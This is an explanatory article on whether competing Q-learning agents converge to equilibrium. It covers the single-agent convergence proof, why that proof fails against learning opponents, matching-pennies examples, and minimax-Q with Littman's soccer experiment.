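# Convergence and equilibrium behaviour of multi-agent Q-learning in competitive games

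## What is Q-learning, and what would it mean for competing learners to converge?

Q-learning is a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Christopher Watkins introduced it in his 1989 doctoral thesis at Cambridge. The agent needs no model of its surroundings. It keeps a table with one number for every action in every situation, and after each action it uses the reward to correct the corresponding number. When a single agent does this in an environment whose rules stay the same, the numbers provably approach their correct values.

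That guarantee covers a single learner. Researchers and firms also run several learners against each other, in settings such as board games and electronic markets. Each learner is then part of the others' environment, so when one changes its behaviour, the rewards the others can expect also change. Whether such a system settles depends on the game, the learning rule and how one defines "settle".

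### One learner in a fixed environment

The standard model of a single agent's task is the Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. At each step the agent observes the current state s and picks an action a. It then receives a reward r, and the process moves to a new state s′. "Markov" means that the probabilities of each reward and next state depend only on s and a, not on earlier events. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random.

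Because rewards arrive over time, the agent needs a rate of exchange between a reward now and a reward later. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, supplies it: a reward k steps away counts for γ to the power k of its face value. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead is worth about 35 per cent of the same reward today. The Q-value of an action in a state is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward it will get from taking that action there and acting well afterwards. The correct optimal values, written Q⋆, satisfy the Bellman equation:

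Q⋆(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max_b Q⋆(s′, b)

Here R(s, a) is the average reward for taking a in s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′. The sum is over all possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions b available in s′. An agent that had Q⋆ could act optimally by choosing the action with the largest entry in each state.

The agent does not know R or P, so it cannot solve this equation directly. Q-learning puts single observed samples in place of the unknown averages. After each step the agent changes one entry of its table:

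Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The term r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) is a new estimate of the action's value. It adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best action in the next state, according to the current table. The bracket is the new estimate minus the old one, and the step size α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of this difference that the agent adds to the old entry. If the old entry is 5, the reward is 1, the best entry in the next state is 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and the entry moves from 5 to 5.5.

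The new estimate depends on other entries in the table, which may also be wrong, so it is not obvious that the entries will converge. Watkins and Dayan proved in *Q-Learning* (1992) that every entry converges to its optimal value with probability 1. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, gave a simpler proof that connected Q-learning to stochastic approximation, the general theory of solving equations from noisy measurements. Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, used a related method to prove the same result under weaker assumptions. Apart from technical limits on how much rewards may vary, the result requires three conditions.

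The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan acknowledged that this may seem a strong condition, but noted that no method could guarantee finding the best policy in a random environment under a weaker one.

The step sizes for each entry must add up to infinity, while their squares must add up to a finite number. The infinite sum lets an entry reach the right value from any starting point, and the finite sum of squares ensures that the corrections shrink fast enough for the noise to average out. Setting α to 1/n at the nth visit meets both conditions. A constant α of 0.1 violates the second, so the entry keeps fluctuating with every random reward. Step sizes of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on violate the first because they add up to only 1, so the entry can settle before it reaches the right value.

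The environment must also stay fixed, so the average rewards and transition probabilities may depend on the state and the action but not on time. For a single agent, this condition is easy to overlook because it is part of the definition of a Markov decision process. The proof requires it, but it is the condition that competing learners violate.

The theorem also assumes a table with a separate entry for each state and action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) still lists the lack of global convergence guarantees outside the tabular case as one of the field's practical weaknesses. The theorem describes only the limit of infinite experience, and Tsitsiklis left the speed of convergence for further research.

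### Exploring, and learning from one's own exploration

An agent that always takes the action with the highest entry (the greedy action) may never discover that another action is better, so it has to explore. Two ways of exploring recur throughout the literature on competing learners. Under epsilon-greedy choice, the agent picks an action uniformly at random with small probability ε and otherwise takes the greedy action. Under softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann exploration, it picks action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/T), where a higher temperature T makes the choice more random. If two actions have entries 1 and 0, the agent takes the first about 73 per cent of the time at T = 1, about 52 per cent at T = 10, and almost always at T = 0.1.

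Softmax probabilities change smoothly with the table entries, but epsilon-greedy probabilities depend only on which entry is largest. If the two largest entries are nearly equal, a tiny correction that reverses their order switches the agent from mostly playing one action to mostly playing the other. This matters little for a single agent in a fixed environment, because the two actions are nearly equally good, but an opponent may be able to exploit the switch.

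Q-learning can learn from experience generated by either of these rules, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The update uses the largest entry for the next state, whether or not the agent then takes the corresponding action. Q-learning is therefore an off-policy method, meaning that it learns the value of the greedy policy while the agent follows another. This property also explains why an operator can sometimes interrupt a Q-learner without distorting what it learns. Tsitsiklis's version of the theorem allows the agent to choose actions based on past experience, as both exploration rules do. By his account, the 1992 proof had implicitly ruled that out.

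Sarsa, a close relative, shows what the alternative looks like. Its update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where a′ is the action the agent actually takes in the next state, exploratory or not. Sarsa is on-policy: it learns the value of the policy the agent is following, with its exploration included. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, illustrated the difference with a three-state problem in which one of the agent's two routes passes through a state with a costly action. With no exploration and a discount factor of 0.9, the risky route is better, at 75.8 against 74.9. If the agent explores half the time, it will sometimes blunder into the costly action, and the safe route comes out ahead, at 58.8 against 58.6. Q-learning converges to the ranking for an agent that never explores,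 whereas Sarsa takes the blunders into account.

Sarsa therefore reaches the optimal values only if its exploration fades. Singh and colleagues proved convergence for agents that try every action infinitely often but become greedy in the limit, for example by setting ε to c/n at the nth visit to a state, with c between 0 and 1. Q-learning's values converge without this fading, but its behaviour becomes optimal only if exploration fades. Even a lone Q-learner with a constant ε of 0.1 learns the optimal values but still acts at random a tenth of the time.

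### From one agent to a game

The simplest multi-agent setting is the matrix game. Each player picks an action without seeing the other's choice, and the pair of actions determines each player's payoff. Players may randomise, so a strategy, which reinforcement learning calls a policy, assigns a probability to each action. In a zero-sum game the players' payoffs always add up to zero, while in a general-sum game they can be related in any way.

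Matching pennies is the standard small example of pure conflict. Two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 otherwise, and player 2 gets the opposite.

| Player 1's payoff | Player 2 shows Heads | Player 2 shows Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows Heads | +1 | −1 |
| Player 1 shows Tails | −1 | +1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Every matrix game with finitely many players and actions has at least one if players may randomise (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022, *Independent learning in stochastic games*). Matching pennies has exactly one. If player 2 shows Heads with probability q, player 1 expects 2q − 1 from Heads and 1 − 2q from Tails. When q is above one half, player 1's only best reply is to always show Heads, but player 2 should then always show Tails, which contradicts q being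 above one half. Similar reasoning rules out q below one half, so q must be 1/2. The same argument applies to player 1's probability, so in equilibrium each player shows each side half the time.

At this equilibrium, the opponent plays Heads and Tails with equal probability, so Player 1 earns 0 on average from Heads, Tails or any mixture of them. Player 1 therefore has no incentive to leave the equilibrium but also none to stay, which causes much of the trouble for learners.

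In a two-player zero-sum game, the minimax value is the highest expected payoff a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. In matching pennies, if player 1 shows Heads with probability p, an opponent who knows p can hold player 1's expected payoff down to −|2p − 1|. The best guarantee is therefore 0, at p = 1/2. In two-player zero-sum games, every equilibrium yields the minimax value, so a player who has reached equilibrium cannot be exploited.

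In a general-sum game, an equilibrium can be worse for every player than some other outcome. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two players get −1 each if both cooperate and −3 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −5. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both players would do better if both cooperated.

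In a Nash equilibrium, every player plays a best reply to the others' strategies, which a softmax learner at a positive temperature never quite does. The corresponding concept for such learners is the quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995) to model the noisy choices of human subjects. In the softmax form of QRE, each player's strategy is a softmax response, at that player's temperature, to the others' strategies. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that as the temperature falls to zero, the QRE approach a subset of the Nash equilibria.

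In matching pennies, the Nash equilibrium and the QRE coincide because the game's symmetry makes half and half the unique QRE at every temperature. If player 1's prize for matching on Heads rises from 1 to 3, and player 2's loss rises by the same amount, both players show Heads one third of the time in the Nash equilibrium. In the QRE at temperature 1, player 1 shows Heads about 47 per cent of the time and player 2 about 31 per cent.

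### States, and what each learner sees

Lloyd Shapley introduced Markov games, also called stochastic games, in 1953. Play moves through a sequence of states. In each state, the players choose actions simultaneously, and their joint action determines each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. A Markov game with one player is a Markov decision process, and one with a single state is a repeated matrix game. Every finite Markov game with discounting has a Nash equilibrium in stationary strategies, which depend only on the current state.

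Q-values in a Markov game come in two kinds, and Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, set out how they are related. A joint Q-value Q(s, a₁, a₂) is the discounted reward a player can expect after both players' actions. A local Q-value q(s, a₁) is the average of the joint values over whatever the opponent is likely to do:

q(s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) Q(s, a₁, a₂)

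where π₂(a₂ | s) is the probability that the opponent plays a₂ in state s, and the sum runs over the opponent's actions. The opponent's strategy thus sits inside every local value, and any change in it changes the number that the learner is trying to estimate.

The values an agent can learn depend on whether it observes the other agents' actions. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) distinguished independent learners from joint-action learners, and the field still uses this distinction. An independent learner runs ordinary Q-learning, keeping values only for its own actions and treating the other agents as part of the environment. It may have no information that other agents exist. A joint-action learner observes every agent's action and keeps a value for each combination of actions. In matching pennies, an independent learner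 stores two values, one for Heads and one for Tails, while a joint-action learner stores four.

The four entries are easier to get right because the joint-action learner is estimating fixed quantities. The payoff for Heads against Heads is +1 however the opponent's habits change. But the learner still needs to forecast what the opponent will do before it can act on these values. Claus and Boutilier had their agents count each other's past actions and weight the joint values by those frequencies, so each agent's choices still depended on estimates of a changing opponent. In the cooperative games they studied, the joint-action learners did only slightly better than the independent ones. Joint tables also grow quickly. A toy task from Albrecht and colleagues, with three agents and six actions each, has 216 joint actions in every state. And in many competitive settings a player cannot see what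 its rivals do.

### Four things that can converge

Saying that competing Q-learners "converge" can mean at least four things. The values in their tables may settle. The strategies the players are using may settle, which the literature calls last-iterate convergence. The average of those strategies over time may settle, even if the strategies themselves keep changing. It can also mean that any limit they reach is an equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues use a demanding main criterion, that the strategies in use converge to a solution of the game. They treat convergence of averages or of payoffs as weaker criteria for algorithms that cannot meet it.

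Matching pennies is enough to show that these are different. Suppose two players follow a crude rule in which the loser of each round switches to the other side of the coin and the winner keeps the same side. Starting from Heads against Heads, they play the following rounds and then repeat them.

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | +1 |
| 2 | Heads | Tails | −1 |
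| 3 | Tails | Tails | +1 |
| 4 | Tails | Heads | −1 |

Over each cycle, both players show Heads exactly half the time, each of the four combinations comes up equally often, and the average payoff is 0, so the time average of play matches the equilibrium. But play never settles, and an opponent who worked out the rule would win every round. Suppose each player also keeps Q-values, with a step size of 1/n, without using them to choose actions. Player 1 wins and loses equally often with Heads, and the same is true of Tails, so both Q-values converge to 0, the correct value at equilibrium. A joint-action learner, which keeps a Q-value for each of the four combinations, has exact values after a single cycle. Converged Q-values therefore don't show that the players' behaviour has settled.

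This also happens under less artificial rules. In fictitious play, one of the oldest models of learning in games, each player picks a best reply to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. Ozdaglar and colleagues review the classical result that these frequencies converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum matrix game. But each player chooses a single action each round, so in matching pennies neither ever plays the half-and-half strategy that the frequencies approach.

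Averages can also mislead when they are computed separately for each player. Suppose play alternates between Heads-Heads and Tails-Tails. Each player shows Heads half the time, as in equilibrium, but player 1 wins every round. The correlation shows only in an average over joint actions. Requiring both players to have no regret also rules this case out. A player has no regret if, in the long run, no single fixed action would have earned more on average against the opponent's actual choices. Player 2 does have regret here, since showing Heads every time would have raised its average payoff from −1 to 0. Albrecht and colleagues note that when both players of a zero-sum matrix game have no regret, the frequencies of joint actions approach the set of minimax solutions.

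Strategies can also converge to something that is not an equilibrium. For example, a greedy player 1 might start with table entries of 10 for Heads and 0 for Tails, use step sizes of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and face an opponent who always shows Tails. Player 1 loses every round, but the corrections shrink so fast that the entry for Heads never falls below about 2.2, so it keeps showing Heads forever. Both strategies and the values in use have converged, but not to an equilibrium. The example deliberately breaks the conditions of the single-agent theorem, but it shows that stability alone is not evidence of equilibrium. Payoffs are not sufficient evidence either, because if player 2 plays Heads and Tails with equal probability, player 1's expected payoff is 0 every round, however erratically it plays.

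How closely strategies follow values depends on the rule for choosing actions. Under softmax choice at a fixed temperature, strategies are a smooth function of the values, so if the values settle, the strategies do too. Under greedy choice, strategies can keep switching even as the values settle. At the equilibrium of matching pennies, a learner's values for Heads and Tails are equal, and as they approach each other, a tiny correction can switch a greedy learner between always playing Heads and always playing Tails. Softmax learners, however, may settle away from the Nash equilibrium. If two independent softmax learners settle in a repeated matrix game, with step sizes that meet the theorem's conditions, each one's values equal the true expected payoffs against the other's strategy, and each one's strategy is a softmax response to those values, so by definition they are at a QRE. In ordinary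 matching pennies, both would stop at half Heads and half Tails. In the version with the prize of 3, at temperature 1, player 1 would stop at 47 per cent Heads, compared with one third at the Nash equilibrium.

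## Why does the single-agent convergence proof fail when the opponent also learns?

The single-agent theorem assumes a fixed environment, but a learning opponent keeps changing it. Only one step of the proof uses this assumption, so the rest still works in a game. Identifying that step also shows what would restore the convergence guarantee.

### The proof for a single agent

The proof treats the right-hand side of the Bellman equation as a procedure that turns one table of values into another. Applied to any table Q, it produces a new table HQ:

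(HQ)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max_b Q(s′, b)

H is called the Bellman operator. By the Bellman equation, Q⋆ is a fixed point of H, meaning that H leaves the table Q⋆ unchanged.

H brings any two tables closer together. Let the distance ‖Q − Q′‖ be the largest gap between corresponding entries of Q and Q′. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, write out the argument line by line. It starts by subtracting (HQ′)(s, a) from (HQ)(s, a). Both contain the same reward R(s, a), which cancels, and what remains is

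γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ max_b Q(s′, b) − max_b Q′(s′, b) ]

If no entry of Q differs from its counterpart in Q′ by more than d, the largest entries in a state cannot differ by more than d either. Each bracket is therefore at most d in size, and so is their average. The discount factor reduces this to γd, which gives

‖HQ − HQ′‖ ≤ γ ‖Q − Q′‖

An operator with this property is called a contraction. With γ = 0.9, two tables that start 10 apart are at most 9 apart after one application of H, at most 8.1 apart after two, and less than 1 apart after 22.

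A contraction of this kind has exactly one fixed point. If there were two, H would have to leave both unchanged while bringing them closer together, which is impossible. At least one exists because, when H is applied repeatedly to any starting table, each change is at most γ times the previous one. The changes therefore have a finite sum, and the tables approach a limit, which is a fixed point of H.

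An agent that knew R and P could find Q⋆ in just this way. A Q-learner has only one sampled reward and one sampled next state at a time, so the proof needs a result about noisy updates. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, in *Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, the short conference paper on their 1993 proof, supply it. Let Δ = Q − Q⋆ be the table of errors. Subtracting Q⋆(s, a) from both sides of the Q-learning update gives

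new Δ(s, a) = (1 − α) Δ(s, a) + α F, with F = r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q⋆(s, a)

The convergence theorem states that the error Δ converges to zero with probability 1 under three main requirements. The step sizes must meet the usual two conditions. The variance of F, the error in the latest sample, must grow no faster than the square of Δ. The average of F, given the history so far, must be no larger than γ‖Δ‖.

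The last requirement holds because H is a contraction. The average of r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) is (HQ)(s, a), and Q⋆(s, a) equals (HQ⋆)(s, a). The average of F is therefore the difference between HQ and HQ⋆ at (s, a), which is at most γ‖Δ‖ in size. If the worst error in the table is 10 and γ is 0.9, the average sample for each entry is within 9 of the correct value. Once the noise has averaged out, every entry is within about 9 of its correct value, so the average sample is then within about 8.1, and the errors continue to shrink towards zero.

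### The step that breaks

Against an opponent with a fixed policy π₂, player 1 in a Markov game faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, call this the player's induced process. Its rewards and transitions are averages over the opponent's actions:

R_π(s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) R₁(s, a₁, a₂)

P_π(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

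While π₂ stays the same, the whole proof applies to player 1. When the opponent learns, π₂ changes, and at each time t player 1 faces a different operator H_t with a different fixed point. Each H_t is still a contraction by the factor γ, so a correct table exists at every moment. What no longer works is the bound on F. If Q⋆ is any fixed table that the learner is supposed to approach, the average of F is now H_tQ − Q⋆, which is the sum of two parts:

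(H_tQ − H_tQ⋆) + (H_tQ⋆ − Q⋆)

The first part is at most γ‖Δ‖, as before. The second part was zero when Q⋆ was the fixed point of a single operator. Now it depends on how far the opponent's current policy has shifted the correct values, and it may not shrink no matter how much data the learner collects. In matching pennies with a discount factor of 0, player 1's correct values for Heads and Tails are +1 and −1 against an opponent who always shows Heads, and −1 and +1 against one who always shows Tails. A single switch by a greedy opponent therefore changes each correct value by 2, the full range of the payoffs.

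Regehr and Ayoub's own proof takes a different route but needs the same condition. They use the agent's recorded experience to construct an artificial decision process whose optimal values equal the current entries of the Q-table. They then show that its rewards and transitions approach the real ones, using the Robbins–Monro theorem. Under this theorem, a running estimate with suitable step sizes converges to the mean of its samples if all the samples have the same mean. That condition fails when the opponent changes policy, because the mean changes too.

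*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) concludes that one should not expect an independent learner's values to converge, even with infinite data. It adds that the learner estimates an average over the opponent's changing behaviour, which is not the value of any fixed game. Old experience also becomes misleading, because it came from a combination of policies that the players no longer use.

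The proof can still work in a game if the algorithm keeps the opponents' changing behaviour out of the samples. *Kant-Q* (2026), an algorithm for games in which all players have symmetric roles, updates an agent's table only on steps where every agent happened to choose the same action. On those steps the rewards and transitions depend only on the state and the shared action, so each agent is learning about one fixed decision process and the standard theorem applies. But the resulting table covers only cases where everyone acts alike, so it has no entry for Heads against Tails, for example.

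### Ten rounds of matching pennies

A small example shows that the learners can fail to settle, which the gap in the proof does not establish by itself. Two independent Q-learners play matching pennies with a step size of 0.5, a discount factor of 0 and no exploration. Each player chooses the action with the higher Q-value, then moves that value halfway towards the payoff it received. Player 1 starts with Q-values of 0.5 for Heads and 0.1 for Tails, and player 2 starts with 0.4 for Heads and 0 for Tails.

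In the table below, each pair of numbers gives the value of Heads, then of Tails. The last column shows the payoff player 1 would have received from each action in that round. These payoffs are the correct values of player 1's actions against player 2's current choice.

| Round | Player 1, player 2 | Player 1's payoff | Player 1's values afterwards | Player 2's values afterwards | Player 1's correct values |
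|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads, Heads | +1 | 0.750, 0.100 | −0.300, 0.000 | +1, −1 |
| 2 | Heads, Tails | −1 | −0.125, 0.100 | −0.300, 0.500 | −1, +1 |
| 3 | Tails, Tails | +1 | −0.125, 0.550 | −0.300, −0.250 | −1, +1 |
| 4 | Tails, Tails | +1 | −0.125, 0.775 | −0.300, −0.625 | −1, +1 |
| 5 | Tails, Heads | −1 | −0.125, −0.113 | 0.350, −0.625 | +1, −1 |
| 6 | Tails, Heads | −1 | −0.125, −0.556 | 0.675, −0.625 | +1, −1 |
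| 7 | Heads, Heads | +1 | 0.438, −0.556 | −0.163, −0.625 | +1, −1 |
| 8 | Heads, Heads | +1 | 0.719, −0.556 | −0.581, −0.625 | +1, −1 |
| 9 | Heads, Heads | +1 | 0.859, −0.556 | −0.791, −0.625 | +1, −1 |
| 10 | Heads, Tails | −1 | −0.070, −0.556 | −0.791, 0.188 | −1, +1 |

In round 1 player 2 loses with Heads, and its entry for Heads falls from 0.4 to −0.3. Tails, still at 0, is now the larger entry, so player 2 switches. Player 1 has just raised its estimate of Heads to 0.75, which is now badly wrong. Player 1 loses round 2, switches to Tails and wins the next two rounds, until player 2 switches back. By round 7 the players have been through all four outcomes and are both playing Heads again.

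Play keeps cycling through the four outcomes in the order shown and cannot stay at any of them. The winner of a round raises the entry it used, which was already the larger one, so it never switches while it is winning. The loser lowers the entry it used towards −1, while its other entry stays fixed above −1. If the loser keeps losing, the entry it is using must eventually drop below the other, and then the loser switches and starts to win.

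The example also violates two other conditions of the single-agent theorem, since the step size is constant and the players do not explore, but neither violation keeps the cycle going. Against an opponent who always shows Heads, the same player 1 would win every round, and its entry for Heads would approach the correct value of 1. Shrinking the step sizes would not end the cycle if they still add up to infinity, because the entry for a losing action would keep falling towards −1 until the player switched, though this would take longer. Exploration makes the order of play less regular, and with softmax choice the outcome depends on the temperature.

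### Correct values do not supply a strategy

Even if the moving-target problem were solved and each player in matching pennies had the correct equilibrium values, 0 for Heads and 0 for Tails, a greedy player could not tell from those values that it should play each action half the time. If it breaks ties in favour of Heads, it plays Heads every time, and an opponent that notices can win every round. Breaking ties at random helps only while the two values are exactly equal.

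A single agent does not need to mix actions, because in a Markov decision process some deterministic policy is always optimal. In a game, the actions that a player mixes in equilibrium must have equal values, since otherwise the player would drop the worse one. The equilibrium also requires the player to mix them in particular proportions, which its own values do not determine.

In a version of matching pennies where a match on Heads is worth 3, both players show Heads one third of the time in equilibrium, and player 1's Heads and Tails values are both 1/3. In the ordinary game, both players show Heads half the time and both values are 0. The two values are equal in each game, so they don't determine how often player 1 should show Heads. That proportion depends on player 2's payoffs. If player 1 shows Heads with probability p, player 2 expects 1 − 4p from Heads and 2p − 1 from Tails, and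 these are equal only at p = 1/3. An independent learner does not observe those payoffs. If the game is known to be zero-sum, a joint-action learner can calculate them from its own table, but it must then solve for the mixture instead of picking the largest entry.

Some convergence proofs rule out ties between action values by assumption. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026), which analyses epsilon-greedy learners, assumes that an agent's actions all have different values against every combination of policies its opponents can use. Otherwise the agent could keep alternating between tied actions. The assumption is reasonable for the epsilon-greedy policies in that analysis, which favour a single action in every state. It cannot hold at an equilibrium like that of matching pennies, which requires each player's two actions to have equal value.

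### When the opponent settles

The extra term H_tQ⋆ − Q⋆ need not be zero at every step. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, state a version of the stochastic-approximation result in which the average of F may exceed γ‖Δ‖ by an amount c_t that goes to zero over time. If the opponent's policy settles, so do the rewards and transitions it induces, and the extra term goes to zero when Q⋆ is defined as the correct table against the opponent's final policy. The Q-learner's values then converge to Q⋆, and if its exploration fades in the right way, its behaviour becomes a best response. For example, if the opponent in matching pennies ends up showing Heads 60 per cent of the time, player 1's values for Heads and Tails approach 0.2 and −0.2, and it learns to show Heads.

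Sayin and colleagues call a learner with this property rational. The opponent may take any amount of time to become stationary. But when two Q-learners play each other, each one's guarantee depends on the other becoming stationary first.

In matching pennies, the policies of two Q-learners whose exploration fades cannot both converge. If they did, each learner would end up playing a best response to the other. That would be a Nash equilibrium, and the game's only Nash equilibrium has both players choosing each action with probability one half. But as exploration fades, a greedy learner plays one action almost with certainty in any given round, unless its two Q-values are exactly equal, and the next update would break such a tie. Its policy therefore cannot approach equal probabilities.

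One solution is to make the opponent appear stationary for long enough to learn against it. In *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, the learners hold their acting policies fixed for a whole batch of steps, so each learner's target can change only between batches. Sayin and colleagues instead have each agent update one of its estimates much more slowly than the other.

### Two early experiments on cooperative tasks

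The first experiments with several Q-learners were on cooperative tasks. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Independent vs. Cooperative Agents* (Tan, 1993) simulated hunters chasing randomly moving prey on a grid. Each hunter ran Q-learning with softmax action selection. It could see prey only within a limited distance, and its state was the relative position of the nearest visible prey. Hunters received a reward for capturing prey and a small penalty for every other move.

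When a single hunter could make a capture, independent learners did far better than hunters moving at random. Sharing policies or recorded episodes sped up learning but did not improve the final result. Independent learners had difficulty with a joint task, in which a capture required two hunters in or next to the prey's cell. With two prey on the grid, each independent hunter tended to learn to head straight for one. The hunters succeeded only if they chose the same prey and were penalised otherwise, and their performance kept fluctuating during training. Hunters that could also see their partner learned more slowly at first, because they had many more states to explore, but soon overtook the independent ones.

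This is weak evidence for the moving-target problem in particular. Tan's explanation was that the independent hunters could not tell a nearby partner from a distant one, which would handicap a hunter even if its partner's policy were fixed. Tan also used a single step size and temperature throughout, so we should expect some fluctuation anyway.

Claus and Boutilier avoided hidden states by using repeated matrix games in which both agents receive the same reward. They warned that convergence was not guaranteed in general because each agent was learning in a non-stationary environment. In their simplest game, the agents earned 10 if they chose matching actions and 0 otherwise. Two independent learners that explored purely at random would both learn a value of 5 for each action, which is correct against a random partner but does not show them how to coordinate. With softmax choice and a falling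 temperature, the agents coordinated within about 50 rounds, reaching each of the two equilibria in roughly half of the 100 trials.

A second game had two good equilibria worth 10, a safe one worth 2, and a penalty if each agent aimed for a different good equilibrium. With a penalty of −100, an action that could earn 10 averages −30 against a partner choosing at random among three actions, while the safe action averages about 0.7. Early exploration therefore led the agents to the safe equilibrium almost every time, and each agent's behaviour there reinforced the other's value estimates. They reached a good equilibrium more often when the penalty was smaller.

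Sayin and colleagues cite both papers as cases of non-convergence, which does not fit Claus and Boutilier's main result. Under their theorem, both independent and joint-action learners in these cooperative games reach a deterministic equilibrium with probability approaching 1, though not necessarily the best equilibrium. The theorem requires the usual step sizes, continued sampling of every action, and exploration that fades. They argue informally that if the agents are not at an equilibrium, one will eventually find a better reply while the other keeps its action. Because the reward is shared, each such switch benefits both agents, so the switches must eventually stop. In matching pennies, a better reply for one player is a loss for the other, and the switches cycle.

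More recent work with shared rewards fits this pattern. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that its independent Q-learners violate the stationarity assumption, but that such learners still converge in practice because the shared reward consistently favours actions that are good for everyone. Claus and Boutilier were cautious about the practical value of their theorem in complicated games because fading exploration makes each switch take longer than the last. They also expected their ideas to extend to zero-sum games because fictitious play converges there too, but in those games only the frequencies of past actions converge.

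## Which multi-agent versions of Q-learning are guaranteed to reach equilibrium?

Independent Q-learners lose the single-agent convergence guarantee because each one's update target depends on the opponent's current policy. Several algorithms avoid this by computing the target from the game's payoffs alone. Each agent keeps a table of values for joint actions and, at every update, solves a small matrix game where ordinary Q-learning takes a maximum. This restores the full convergence proof in two-player zero-sum games, but usually not in general-sum games, because a tiny change in the table can cause a large jump in the equilibrium payoffs.

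### Minimax-Q

Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced minimax-Q for two-player zero-sum Markov games. After the players choose a₁ and a₂ in state s, player 1 receives r, observes the new state s′ and updates one entry:

Q(s, a₁, a₂) ← Q(s, a₁, a₂) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − Q(s, a₁, a₂) ]

V(s′) = max_π min_a₂ Σ π(a₁) Q(s′, a₁, a₂)

V(s′) is the minimax value of the matrix game whose payoffs are the Q-values for s′. This is the highest expected payoff that any mixed strategy π can guarantee in that state.

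If those entries are the payoffs of matching pennies with a prize of 3 for matching on Heads, V(s′) is 1/3, which player 1 guarantees by showing Heads one third of the time. Ordinary Q-learning applied to the joint table would use the largest entry, 3, which player 1 gets only if the opponent also shows Heads. In larger games, a linear program, which maximises a quantity under linear constraints, finds both the value and the strategy that guarantees it. That strategy specifies how to mix actions, which an independent learner cannot work out from correct values alone.

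The contraction argument now works again. The operator behind the update is

(HQ)(s, a₁, a₂) = R(s, a₁, a₂) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) V(s′)

If corresponding entries of two tables differ by at most d, then the payoffs of any given strategy against any given reply also differ by at most d. The strategy's worst-case payoffs therefore differ by at most d, and so do the best worst-case payoffs over all strategies. The discount factor reduces this bound to γd, as in the single-agent proof. H does not depend on the opponent's policy, so its single fixed point does not change. The opponent's actions affect which entries player 1 updates, but not the values those entries approach.

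Littman gave no convergence proof for the learning rule in 1994, but Szepesvári and Littman published one in 1999. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* cites this proof and notes that the method requires the agent to observe the opponent's actions, know the structure of the game and solve a matrix game at every step. The proof also requires the players to keep trying every joint action in every state, which player 1 cannot ensure alone. For example, player 1 cannot learn what happens against Tails if the opponent never plays it.

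Minimax-Q is not a rational learner either. Against an opponent who always shows Heads in ordinary matching pennies, it still plays each side half the time and averages 0 per round, when it could earn 1 every round. Littman defended the cautious strategy, arguing that a clever opponent could lead a continually adapting agent to learn a poor policy and then exploit it.

### The soccer experiment

Littman tested the algorithm on a simplified soccer game on a four-by-five grid. Each of two players moves one square in any of four directions or stands still, and the game carries out the two moves in random order. If a player tries to enter the other's square, the move fails and the stationary player gets the ball. Carrying the ball into the correct goal scores a point. A defender can therefore win the ball by standing where the attacker wants to go. Every deterministic attack has a defence that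 can block it indefinitely, so the attacker has to randomise.

Littman trained four policies for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, which ignores the opponent's actions. One learner of each type trained against a random player and the other against a copy of itself. He then froze each policy and played it against a random player, a hand-written deterministic player and a "challenger", a new Q-learner trained to beat it. The figures are percentages of completed games won.

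| Frozen policy | Against random player | Against hand-written player | Against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, trained against itself | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning, trained against random | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning, trained against itself | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

The challengers are the relevant test, because the minimax value is a guarantee against the worst opponent. Neither ordinary Q-learner won a game against its challenger, yet the self-trained one had the best record against the hand-written player. Littman attributed this to luck because its defence happened to be perfect against that opponent. Good results against a few fixed opponents are therefore poor evidence that a policy is hard to exploit.

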